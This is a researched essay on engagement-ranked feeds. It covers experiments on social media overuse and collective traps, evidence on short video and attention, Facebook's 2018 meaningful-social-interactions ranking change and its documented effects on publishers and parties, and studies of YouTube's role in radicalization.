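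Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, tried to separate habit from lack of self-control. They recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and had them install an Android app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. For three weeks, a randomly chosen group earned $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less, as one would expect if use is partly habit.

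Another randomly chosen group could set daily limits on each app. The limits took effect the next day, and most of the group could not override them immediately. Although nobody paid them to do so, 78 per cent set limits that constrained their use and kept them to the end, and use fell by 22 minutes a day over twelve weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, which they would have no reason to do if they were already spending their time as they wished.

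Participants predicted their own use fairly well. Those who received neither treatment underestimated their future use by only about 6 minutes a day, or 4 per cent. But those who knew that the payments were coming hardly cut down beforehand, although this would have made the later cuts easier. The assumption that a reflective self avoids visits that are not worthwhile therefore looks too generous.

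Allcott and colleagues then fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems account for 31 per cent of use, or 48 minutes a day on average. This is more than the 22 minutes because overuse today builds a habit that increases use tomorrow. The estimate depends on the model's assumptions about demand and how fast habits fade, though most of the alternatives they tried gave larger effects. The participants were volunteers, and the surveys guided them through setting their limits, which probably increased the tool's effect. The excess also varied widely between participants. It was less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of them and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent.

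A defender can find support in the same experiment. About 42 per cent of participants did not want to change how much they used their phones, and most thought the phone made their lives better. The paid group's wellbeing rose by 0.09 SD, mainly because they reported better concentration, with no clear change in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. The 2026 brief puts the loss from overuse at $4.62 per person every three weeks, or about $80 a year for each user and $20.3 billion across the United States. That is well under half of the lowest estimate of what a single platform is worth to its users, so people can overuse a platform and still be better off for having it.

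### When everyone else stays on

These valuations all assume that other people keep using the platform. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked more than 1,000 American college students what they would want if the others left too.

The researchers first asked students who used TikTok or Instagram how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The students knew they might get a randomly drawn offer, but only if their answers showed they would accept it, so they gained nothing by exaggerating. The researchers then described a larger study that would go ahead if two-thirds of the students at a university signed up, and in which all participants there would deactivate. They asked each student how much they would need to be paid to deactivate once the others had been asked to, and finally how much they would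 pay, or need to be paid, for everyone to deactivate together.

| Average for current users, four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving while others stay | would need $55 | would need $47 |
| Leaving after others have been asked to leave | would need $39 | would need $37 |
| Everyone leaving together | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

By the usual measure, TikTok is worth $55 a month to a user, but the same user would pay $24 for nobody on campus to be on it. The two figures are compatible because the $55 is how much better using TikTok is than being the only person who has left, while the $24 is how much better a campus without TikTok would be than using it. Being the only one to leave is therefore about $79 worse than a campus without TikTok. In the terms of Kleinberg's model, W, the value of doing something else, has dropped because everyone else is on the app. Bursztyn and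 colleagues call this a product market trap and point out that it can catch people with perfect self-control.

Their follow-up brief, *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), adds that students who did not use the platforms would pay even more to have them gone. Among users who wanted everyone off a platform but stayed on it themselves, 76 per cent on Instagram and 40 per cent on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason. When the researchers ran the same experiment with map apps, students wanted money to give them up both individually and collectively, so the results do not come from a general dislike of phone apps.

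The evidence is stronger for TikTok than for Instagram, where fewer than half of users would pay for a collective exit and the average is only $6. Roughly half of the students who began the surveys declined to take part in the deactivation study, and those who agreed may have been unusually keen on a break. When asked a simpler question, only 33 per cent of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without the app, although 60 per cent would pay for a month without it on campus. Some of them may have wanted a shared break from TikTok more than a permanent end to it. However, students who thought the mass deactivation more likely to happen put a more negative value on the platform, so doubts about whether it would go ahead probably caused the estimates to understate how negative that value was.

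### Short video and attention span

Many people now suspect that short videos have damaged their ability to concentrate. Ranking may have helped make the videos short. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute paper, TikTok treats watching a video to the end as a strong signal, and viewers are more likely to finish a ten-second video than a ten-minute one. Clips under 15 seconds continued to dominate TikTok after it lifted its limit on length. YouTube's watch-time formula, by contrast, favoured the ten-minute video about bow ties, so ranking's effect on length depends on which kind of engagement a company chooses to count.

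The main evidence on attention is *Feeds, Feelings, and Focus*, a meta-analysis by Nguyen, Walters and colleagues, published in *Psychological Bulletin* in September 2025. It pools the results of 71 studies covering 98,299 people, as Silicon Canals reports, and finds a moderate correlation between heavier use of short video and poorer cognition, with the strongest links for attention and self-control.

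Many of these studies measured viewing and attention at a single point in time, and esanum's *TikTok and Co* notes that the researchers draw no causal conclusion. People who struggle to concentrate may prefer short clips. The links were strongest where researchers measured use with addiction scales. These scales ask whether people lose control of their viewing, so they partly measure self-control, and some of the correlation comes from the questionnaire. In a 2026 survey of medical students, *Association of Short-Form Video Use With Attention Control and Sleep Quality*, those who used short video more often had weaker attention control, but the time they spent watching made no significant difference. If the clips themselves weakened attention, time spent watching should matter.

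Following people over time helps a little in separating cause from effect. *Algorithmic short-video music consumption and academic related functions* surveyed university students in three waves and found that heavier use preceded lower attentional control, but several links in the opposite direction were also significant. Laboratory results differ on what is affected. PsyPost's *Active short video use linked to altered attention and brain connectivity* describes a study in which people who liked and commented on videos as they watched were less ready to respond to sudden signals, but short video use had no clear relationship with executive control, which includes the ability to ignore distractions. *Mobile phone short video use negatively impacts attention functions* (Yan, Su and colleagues, 2024) has a causal title, but its sample was only 48 people, which gives any correlation a margin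 of error of nearly 0.3 in either direction.

Experiments have so far looked at short-term effects. *Swiping more, thinking less* found that swiping through a feed of short videos made people less inclined to think analytically, and that the swiping, rather than the content, was responsible. That points to the app's design more than to the ranking, since a chronological feed of short clips would need just as much swiping. At San Diego State University, Cole and Santana tested the effect of scrolling through TikTok before reading, and SDSU (2025) reports a link with poorer focus. Cole had noticed as a student that it took a while to get back into studying after a TikTok break, which is a real drawback but different from a shorter attention span.

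The payments in *Digital Addiction* provide better causal evidence because they were assigned at random. People who were paid to cut down reported concentrating better and being less distracted. But they were judging their own concentration, and they knew they had cut down. They had also cut their use of six kinds of app, so the improvement may have come from picking up the phone less often. In May 2026, *Impact of Short-Form Videos on Screentime and Sleep* (Agarwal and Ananthakrishnan, 2026) still described causal evidence on how short video affects behaviour as limited. It is reasonable to believe that people concentrate worse during and soon after heavy use, but no one has shown that the effect lasts once they stop.

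### How much of the defence survives

The claim about totals holds for most adults, as long as everyone else's behaviour stays the same. Around nine in ten student users of TikTok and Instagram wanted money to quit while others stayed. But the claim does not support the conclusion that a popular platform must be good for its users, at least for students on TikTok.

The claim about extra minutes is weaker, since a longer session may only mean that people found it harder to stop. The experiments do not prove that ranking caused the unwanted third of people's use, because none of them changed only the ranking. Someone who deactivates Facebook loses its notifications and groups along with its feed. The limits people set for themselves also covered web browsers, which do not rank anything. A chronological Instagram could trap students just as well if all their friends were on it.

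Allcott and colleagues suggest that a feature is addictive if people choosing in advance would rather not have it, and merely engaging if it makes them want to allow themselves more time. They say policy and litigation both need more research on this distinction. A platform could start by asking users in the morning which ranking they want that evening. Platforms already run surveys, but Cooper and Arnao, of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, say platforms give far more weight to predicted engagement than to survey responses.

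Cooper and Arnao blame weak competition for this. Users who dislike the feed have no other platform where their friends are, so companies can put advertisers first. TikTok complicates their argument, since it broke into the market and its rivals copied its feed. They answer that TikTok competed by maximizing engagement more effectively, under the same advertising incentives as its rivals. More competition might help if users could judge the difference between feeds before joining. But if Kleinberg and colleagues are right, a new platform that measured its success by session length would repeat the mistake even if it carried no advertising.

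## 2017 to 2020: Facebook's change to meaningful social interactions

Facebook had its own doubts about time spent as a measure. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, quotes Adam Mosseri, then head of the News Feed, as saying in January 2018 that the company was "slightly overvaluing how much time people spend on our platform" and undervaluing their interactions with one another. Facebook responded by ranking posts by meaningful social interactions (MSI), a weighted count of likes, reactions, comments and reshares. It presented the change as a correction, but within a year its own researchers were reporting that the new ranking rewarded outrage in politics and news.

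Outsiders know this episode in unusual detail because Frances Haugen, a former member of Facebook's Civic Integrity team, gave American regulators and Congress a large set of internal documents in 2021. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, puts the total at more than 1,300 and lists those that the news site Gizmodo has published. Haugen worked among people whose job was to find harm, so the collection probably holds more memos about what went wrong than about what went right.

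### A formula in a little over a month

Likes, comments and reshares on Facebook fell throughout 2017. Original posts had been declining for years despite the company's efforts to stop the decline. Hagey and Horwitz's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a 2021 Wall Street Journal article based on internal company documents, reports that staff feared people would eventually leave. A data scientist wrote in 2020 that the teams "never really figured out why metrics declined", though they suspected that video and other professional content had crowded out ordinary people's posts.

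*Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, describes a May 2018 presentation by a Facebook employee which suggests that ranking may have contributed to a decline in personal sharing. The employee accepted that ranking made people use Facebook more, since use dropped immediately wherever the company turned it off. But the employee argued that because a ranked feed hides posts from dull acquaintances, people can add friends with almost no downside, and friendship on the site comes to mean "I might conceivably care about something you share someday." People then share fewer personal things. Other employees disagreed. If the employee was right, Facebook was trying to revive conversation between friends with a tool that had helped weaken what "friend" meant.

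Managers chose meaningful social interactions as the News Feed's goal in November 2017, and staff had until the end of the year to decide how much weight to give each type of action. Staff surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. People cared more about who responded than about how. Many put a low value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as an interaction between the sharer and that person's friends. Staff also studied experiments in which some posts received a few more likes or comments than usual, and used the results to predict how many more posts the authors would write. The weights therefore reflected both what users found meaningful and what kept them posting.

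Metz gives the values for the first half of 2018:

| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz give different values for event replies but agree on the rest. A comment counted as significant if it contained at least five different words or similar units. Facebook then adjusted the points for how close the two people were, multiplying by 0.5 if their only connection was a shared group and by 0.3 if they were strangers.

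These rules did not distinguish conversations from quarrels. Just Security, summarizing Haugen's complaints to the Securities and Exchange Commission, reports that MSI covered any interaction between two different users, including a reply to someone's comment on a public post. The reply "You are a complete idiot", which has five different words, would have earned 30 × 0.3 = 9 points if sent to a stranger under a news story, or nine times the basic value of a like.

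The public announcement, *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018), gave gentler examples, such as a friend asking for advice or travel tips. Facebook would put friends and family ahead of publishers and businesses, and would keep demoting posts that goaded people into commenting. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook but to find that time more valuable. The company said much less in public about the fall in comments and shares. Its staff saw no conflict between the two motives. An employee in an internal training video spoke of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, and added that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

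A Facebook spokeswoman told CNN that the company had tested the scale three times on some of its users before launch. Such tests could not show how publishers would respond, because a publisher has little reason to rewrite its headlines while only a small share of its readers have the new ranking.

### Counting what other people would do

MSI originally counted interactions that had already happened. To rank a feed by MSI, Facebook had to predict those interactions, as X does when it estimates the chance of a reply. Facebook also used a term called "downstream MSI", which ranked a post higher if the model predicted that people would comment on it or share it as it passed down a chain of reshares.

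In a simplified example with invented numbers, a user has a 0.05 chance of writing a significant comment on a cousin's news, which is worth 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 points. The same user has a 0.01 chance of commenting on an angry political story, worth 0.3, and a 0.02 chance of resharing it without a comment, worth 0.1. The cousin's news ranks first, by 1.5 to 0.4. But if a reshare of the story would draw four significant comments from the user's friends, those are worth 120 points, and a 0.02 chance of 120 points adds 2.4. The story now scores 2.8 and ranks first, mainly because of what other people might do with it.

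### What the staff found

By Facebook's own measures, the change worked at first. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful, and those posts were more trustworthy. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but Metz describes an internal note from November 2019 that lists time spent looking at the News Feed among the measures that rose. Both may be true if people spent less time on other parts of Facebook.

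The gains were uneven and did not last. In April 2018 staff found that MSI was reducing daily use among Android owners in India, and by the end of September Facebook was mixing more video into the feed in 11 countries. In repeated surveys that summer, many users said that their feeds had got worse. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimizing for MSI no longer increased the number of visits.

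Publishers lost traffic, as Facebook had warned. In the first half of 2018, traffic fell by 13 per cent at BuzzFeed, 46 per cent at Breitbart and 53 per cent at Topix, a site known for local forums. That autumn BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, wrote to a senior Facebook official about a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while the company's videos and its articles on animals and self-care struggled. Peretti said staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform."

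BuzzFeed depended on Facebook traffic, so it had good reason to complain about a change that reduced it. But in a November 2018 memo, a Facebook researcher also reported that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative. The same was true across 13 other popular publishers and sites. This is a correlation, and a divisive article may draw both clicks and insults without either causing the other. It still supported the researcher's point that a publisher could profit by provoking people. The memo concluded that the financial incentives Facebook created did not appear to match its mission.

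Political parties said much the same. In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported on conversations with parties in several European countries. A Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had led it to shift from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80 per cent negative. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents brought the most engagement. They told the researchers that they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works." Similar complaints came from Taiwan and India.

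Data from outside the company support only part of this. Stars and Stripes (2021), carrying a Washington Post report from Warsaw, describes an analysis by Dominik Batorski, a founder of the analytics firm Sotrender. After 2018, negative posts by Polish parties were more likely to be among the most widely shared, which had previously been more mixed. But Civic Platform, one of the two largest parties, seems to have turned negative in 2015, when it lost power, and its rival Law and Justice became more positive on its main page after 2018. Batorski could study only official pages, and much of the political conflict took place elsewhere. In Spain, insults and threats on public pages about politics rose by 43 per cent in the 15 months after the Catalan clashes of autumn 2017, but the secession crisis alone could account for that increase.

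Comparing Facebook with Twitter helps separate the effects of Facebook's change from those of national events, which affect both platforms. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* reports a study of local party pages in the United States from 2016 to 2021. By the autumn of 2018, engagement with Republican pages had risen markedly on Facebook but not on Twitter. Kevin Reuning, one of the researchers, said they could not tell what had caused the rise without access to the algorithm. The rise is also surprising if the change was an attempt to hold back conservative videos, as Donald Trump's former digital strategist, Brad Parscale, believed.

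### Parties and publishers adapt to the feed

The changes in what parties posted are the best example in this case of reverse adaptation, Winner's term for fitting ends to means. Just Security quotes the April 2019 report as saying that parties felt Facebook's change had forced them into negative messages, "with the downstream effect of leading them into more extreme policy positions." Sharpening its tone to be heard changes only a party's tactics. But if a party picks policies because they do well on Facebook, it is changing its goals to suit a tool it was using to win support for them.

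The evidence for this further step is thin. It consists of what unnamed party officials told Facebook, and politicians who run ugly campaigns have a reason to blame someone else. Their account is still believable, because they were admitting to something discreditable and because publishers with different interests described the same pressure. Stars and Stripes also reported on a party that had no complaint, Poland's far-right Confederation. Tomasz Grabarczyk, who ran its social media, called the ranking a "hate algorithm" and thought his party was good at emotional messages. The party had more Facebook followers than any other Polish party and held 11 seats in parliament. So the ranking may have changed politics both by changing what parties posted and by giving more attention to parties that already posted emotional messages.

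### Three years to devalue the angry emoji

Facebook added five emoji reactions to the like button in 2016. From 2017 it counted each reaction as five likes, on the theory that someone who took the extra step felt more strongly about the post. A staff member asked whether this would fill the feed with more controversial posts than agreeable ones (Nieman Lab, 2021), and a colleague replied that it was possible (Merrill and Oremus, 2021).

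They also trace how the weight of the angry reaction changed. In 2018 Facebook cut the weight of every reaction to that of four likes. The next year its data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, abuse and poor-quality news. From July 2019 staff proposed reducing anger's weight or setting it to zero. Some colleagues objected that anger is a basic human emotion and that protest movements against corrupt governments depend on it. A proposal to weight the reactions differently worldwide failed at the last minute, as did another attempt later that year. In 2020, after further research found that people disliked receiving angry reactions on their own posts, Facebook cut every reaction to 1.5 likes. That September it cut anger to zero and raised love and sadness to 2. Metz found that staff had asked the communications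 department whether 0 or 0.5 would be more "externally defendable".

After Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero, users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were as active as before. Merrill and Oremus don't give the sizes of these effects. The weekly totals help explain why activity didn't fall. People clicked the angry reaction 429 million times a week, compared with 11 billion for love and 63 billion for the plain like. At five points each, angry reactions added about 2.1 billion points a week and love reactions 55 billion. The angry weight can't have made much difference to most posts, but it mattered for the few that attracted most of the anger. Setting it to zero did not address angry comments, and the 2018 formula had given a significant comment six times the weight of an emoji reaction.

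Facebook also tried to demote harmful posts, typically by halving their scores. The average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached a billion. Halving a billion still left a post far above the others, so the demotion failed on the posts that were spreading fastest. Some of the inflation came from the high weights Facebook gave to new features it wanted people to adopt. A live video could get up to 600 times the normal weight until January 2021, when the company capped the multiplier at 60 after the attack on the US Capitol.

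### The downstream term

The fix that most directly addressed the cause targeted reshares. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed reducing the spread of posts that reach people who neither know nor follow the original author. Researchers later identified downstream MSI as a particular problem. Early tests showed that reducing it for civic and health posts cut the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020.

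A fix limited to certain subjects works only if the system can recognize posts about them. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal plan for countries at risk of violence, notes that the software for identifying civic posts missed many of them in those countries. The plan proposed testing three measures that apply whatever a post is about: removing the downstream term for all posts, demoting posts reshared more than once, and slowing posts that were moving quickly along a chain of reshares. Facebook had already demoted deep reshares in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia and found that this reduced inflammatory content. The trial was to run for a month on 4 per cent of users in most of the highest-risk countries, with a quarter of those users as the control group.

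In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, asked Zuckerberg to extend the removal beyond civic and health posts and the few countries where it was already under way. She reported his answer in a memo: "Mark doesn't think we could go broad." Zuckerberg was open to a test, but Facebook would not launch the change "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." According to Just Security's account of Haugen's complaint, internal teams had projected that misinformation would fall by 30 to 50 per cent if Facebook removed the MSI model. If that projection was even roughly right, the company gave up a large benefit. In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less emphasis to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

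A similar trade-off came up in November 2020. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020), in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, describe experiments in which Facebook asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world. Posts that reached many people were more likely to be rated bad. The team trained a model to predict these ratings and demoted the worst posts, which worked but reduced how often people opened Facebook. It then tried a weaker version that demoted more posts, but less strongly. This left more of the objectionable material in the feed but did not reduce visits, and the company approved it.

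Roose and colleagues report that politics was an obstacle as well as engagement. They write that policy executives restricted a tool for demoting posts that provoke many hateful comments, because it would mainly have affected right-wing publishers. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of the work, denied this. He said the tool could punish publishers for what their followers wrote, or let opponents get a page demoted by spamming it.

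### Emergency measures around the 2020 election

Before the presidential election, Facebook had prepared temporary changes it called "break glass" measures. Several days after the vote, when false stories of fraud were among the most popular news on the site, Zuckerberg agreed to give more weight to an internal score for the quality of news publishers. Large outlets such as CNN and NPR became more visible, and partisan pages on both the left and right became less visible. Employees asked whether the "nicer news feed" could stay, but Rosen said the company had never planned to make the changes permanent.

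Facebook made 63 such changes, 12 of which have public descriptions. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) takes those descriptions from a leaked congressional staff memo that Jackson helped to write. One measure demoted posts in proportion to the probability, as estimated by software, that they broke the rules, so a post rated 60 per cent likely to be hate speech lost 60 per cent of its distribution. Facebook ended this measure in early December and brought it back after the Capitol attack of 6 January. Another measure, which demoted posts containing phrases about voter fraud, lapsed on 30 November, returned in January and ended again that month. A few measures stayed in place, including a rule against recommending groups less than 21 days old.

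Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, used Facebook's own data on views of news links to estimate the combined effect. The share of views going to untrustworthy sources was about 24 per cent lower from 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021 than in the months around that period. The researchers compared dates rather than randomized groups, so other events may have contributed, though they suspect that a surge of election falsehoods hid part of the drop. The drop may not have changed anyone's mind, since *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) reports that cutting such content by about 70 per cent had no measurable effect on attitudes.

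### Facebook's defence

Facebook's standard reply was "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No." Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* prints the statement, in which the company also said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed and that contact with friends and family on the platform is better for people than the alternative. In a longer statement, printed in CBS News' *Facebook's response to 60 Minutes' report, "The Facebook Whistleblower"*, the company said that polarization has fallen in some countries where Facebook use has increased. These are good reasons to doubt that Facebook is the main cause of political division. But its researchers had made a narrower claim, that the ranking gave publishers and parties a reason to post divisive material, and the company did not address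 that claim in either statement.

Zuckerberg called it "deeply illogical" to suppose that Facebook deliberately pushed angry content for profit, since advertisers do not want to appear beside it. He may well be right about anyone's intentions, but the formula could have promoted angry content without anyone intending it. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, came closer to addressing this when he said that any optimization gets exploited and that Facebook employed a team to find and limit the damage. The spokeswoman who answered CNN added that MSI had been no "sea change", because the feed already counted likes, comments and shares. She was correct, so some of the harm people attribute to 2018 probably began earlier.

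Facebook said it had adjusted its emergency election measures in response to signals from the platform and law enforcement, and that those it needed "remained in place through February". Jackson's dates show that several of the measures had lapsed in the five weeks before the attack, though not that keeping them would have prevented it.

### Was this drift or a decision?

A critic may think that "drift" understates Facebook's responsibility. In 2020 its chief executive heard that one term in the ranking formula was spreading false posts and that removing it helped, but he kept it for most content because he did not want to lose engagement. No Skolt herder had that kind of authority over the snowmobile. Winner himself complained that people used "unintended consequences" as an excuse, and an executive who knew about the problem and rejected a wider fix can hardly use it.

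This describes 2020 accurately, but not 2017. Nothing in the published record suggests that anyone at Facebook wanted angrier politics. The staff had about a month, they surveyed people about feedback rather than about what they posted, and they could not learn from their tests how publishers would respond. They had some idea of the risk, since somebody had asked whether strong weights on emotion would favour controversy and got a noncommittal answer. Nobody had the job of following up the question, which makes the case close to Winner's "not not intended".

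From the summer of 2018 to the spring of 2019, separate groups at Facebook learned about the effects of the change. One group had the surveys, another had Peretti's email and the data on negative comments, and a third had been to Warsaw. James Barnes, who left Facebook in 2019, said the platform had grown so complex that the company did not understand how the change might backfire. An internal document quoted by Just Security described Facebook as "actively (if not necessarily consciously)" promoting harmful speech. "Drift" is a fair name for the company's conduct in those months, though it became less accurate as each memo added to what the company knew.

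In the second half of 2019, managers began to refuse specific repairs. They rejected a lower weight for anger because they were wary of treating emotions differently, though the change turned out not to reduce activity. Zuckerberg would accept a repair to the downstream term only if it did not materially reduce MSI. Staff had put that measure together in a few weeks as a rough guide to whether friends were enjoying each other's company, and two years later the company was using it to judge corrections to the measure itself. The company had adapted its goals to its own formula, much as the parties had. This helps to explain Zuckerberg's decision, but he could have made a different one, and from April 2020 it was company policy to keep the downstream boost on everything except civic and health posts.

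He could no longer change how other people had adjusted in the meantime. A year after Facebook stopped counting the angry emoji, Grabarczyk's party had noticed little difference.

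## 2018 to 2023: experiments that found little political effect

In 2018, critics accused YouTube of leading viewers step by step to extremism. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote that YouTube "may be one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century." She argued that its recommendation system learned what viewers liked and then recommended increasingly extreme videos. In one reported case, YouTube recommended anti-vaccination conspiracy videos after factual videos about the flu vaccine.

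The accusation was plausible. YouTube had optimized its recommendations for watch time since 2012 and attributed 70 per cent of viewing time to them. If more extreme videos kept people watching longer, the system could have learned to recommend them without anyone at YouTube intending it.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, distinguish two versions of the claim. In a "filter bubble", the system gives viewers more of what they already watch, which is roughly what any recommender does. In a "rabbit hole", which is the version Tufekci claimed, it gives them increasingly extreme videos.

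In 2019 YouTube said it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, those that come close to breaking its rules. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) reports the company's announcement that watch time from recommendations of borderline videos and harmful misinformation had fallen by 50 per cent, and by 70 per cent for recommendations from channels the viewer did not subscribe to. No outsider had checked either figure against records of what people watched. If the figures are right, the old system produced two to three times as much of this viewing, and the critics were right about part of the problem. But most of the detailed evidence comes from after the change, so it can't establish what YouTube was like when the critics were writing.

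### Who reached extreme channels, and how

The first large study, *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019), supported the critics. It collected 72 million comments from 349 channels and compared three political groups with ordinary media channels. The "Intellectual Dark Web" consisted of academics and podcasters who discussed topics like race and gender. The "Alt-lite" denied being white supremacist but entertained white supremacist ideas, and the "Alt-right" openly promoted them.

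The researchers identified people who had commented only on videos from the two milder groups and checked whether they commented on Alt-right videos in later years. Of the 2017 commenters they could still track, about 12 per cent had commented on an Alt-right video by 2018, compared with under 5 per cent of people who had commented only on media channels. About 40 per cent of Alt-right commenters in 2018 had previously commented only on the milder groups.

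This is good evidence that people moved, but it does not show why. Someone who became a white nationalist through friends or an internet forum would leave the same trail of comments. To examine the recommender itself, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues gathered over two million recommendations between May and July 2019 and simulated a viewer who followed five of them at random. Starting from an Alt-lite channel, the simulated viewer reached an Alt-right channel about once in 25 attempts by following recommended channels, but only about once in 2,000 by following recommended videos, the route that worried critics. The simulated viewer had no viewing history, so the experiment could not show what YouTube recommended to someone who already liked such videos.

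*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) used better viewing data, the desktop browsing records of 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019. Most of the data came from before the 2019 change. People who watched mainly far-right channels made up about 0.05 per cent of users, and their number did not grow, although the far right's share of all viewing time rose from 0.17 to 0.30 per cent.

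The records show which page people visited just before each video. For far-right videos, that page was another YouTube video 36 per cent of the time and a page outside YouTube 41 per cent of the time. The researchers count only the 36 per cent as possible recommendations. But YouTube also personalizes its homepage, which preceded another 8 per cent of these views, so the recommender could have been responsible for about 44 per cent of them. The equivalent share for mainstream left-leaning videos was about 51 per cent, with 40 per cent following another video and 11 per cent following the homepage.

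In sessions of 20 or more videos, far-right videos were spread almost evenly, with slightly more near the start. If viewers were going down rabbit holes, these videos should have become more common towards the end. People in the far-right group were also three times as likely as the average YouTube user to visit far-right websites, which suggests that their interest in such material was not limited to YouTube.

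A single viewing session is too short to show a change that takes months. The researchers also followed viewers of "anti-woke" channels, a category that overlaps with the Intellectual Dark Web, over longer periods. On average, 2 per cent of these viewers moved to the far-right group from one month to the next, while 6 per cent of far-right viewers moved the other way. This is compatible with the findings of Horta Ribeiro and colleagues. Many far-right viewers may have come from neighbouring channels, while the group stayed about the same size because others left.

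Chen and colleagues recorded which videos YouTube offered to real people, which neither of the two studies above had done. Between July and December 2020, they had 1,181 Americans install a browser extension that recorded the recommendations beside each video and whether the viewer subscribed to the channel. The researchers sorted political channels into "alternative" ones, such as Steven Crowder's, and "extremist" ones, such as former Ku Klux Klan leader David Duke's. They then counted rabbit holes, adding one condition at a time to what qualified as one.

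| Condition added | Share of participants | Share of all video visits |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 7.3% | 0.17% |
| The channel was of a more extreme type than the one they were watching | 5.4% | 0.07% |
| They did not subscribe to that channel | 4.7% | 0.02% |
| They did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 3.0% | 0.01% |

Only 1 per cent of participants met all four conditions and ended up on an extremist channel. The same share of American adults would be over two million people, but in this sample it was about a dozen, so the estimate is rough. 0.6 per cent of participants accounted for 80 per cent of the time spent on extremist channels, and subscribers to at least one such channel for 85 per cent of the views. About half of all views of alternative and extremist videos came from links outside YouTube.

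The strict definition favours YouTube because it leaves out subscribers. Someone who discovered an extremist channel through a recommendation in 2017 and subscribed would count in 2020 as having sought it out. Chen and colleagues accept that the most susceptible people may have been radicalized before 2019. They also found that viewers of these channels had scored high on hostile sexism in a 2018 survey. Those attitudes came before the viewing recorded in the study, but may not have come before the viewers' first extremist video. If recommendations did build this audience, the 2019 change came too late to prevent that and left the subscriptions in place.

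### What the recommender offered

Researchers who studied YouTube's recommendations tended to blame the system, while those who studied viewers tended to blame viewers' tastes. *Systematic review*, a survey of research on YouTube and problematic content, found that six of seven studies of extremist material implicated the recommender in leading people to it. Researchers disagree partly because their methods measure different things. In an audit, they follow recommendations by hand or with automated accounts to see what YouTube would show a viewer who always followed its suggestions. Browsing records show what people watched, which depends on both what they wanted and what YouTube offered.

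*Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* is an example of the first method. Its automated accounts built up a political viewing history and then always played the next video YouTube suggested. Only accounts with a very right-wing history received a growing number of far-right recommendations. The overall increase in extremity was small, and the researchers acknowledge that they had no data on what real users click.

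Hosseinmardi's group tried to combine the two methods. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, took the viewing histories of 125 real people, most of them heavy viewers of far-right channels. For each person, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all of them. One account then went on to watch the next 60 videos the person had actually chosen. The other three followed rules: play the top suggestion, pick at random from the sidebar, or pick at random from the homepage. The researchers scored each video by how partisan its channel was and calculated

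user's preference = partisanship of the user's own choices − partisanship of the recommended path

For all three rules, people watched more partisan videos than the recommender would have supplied on its own. The difference was largest for the people who watched the most far-right content. In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right viewing history switched to moderate videos. The sidebar stopped offering far-right videos after about 30 moderate videos, though the homepage still showed a few after 90.

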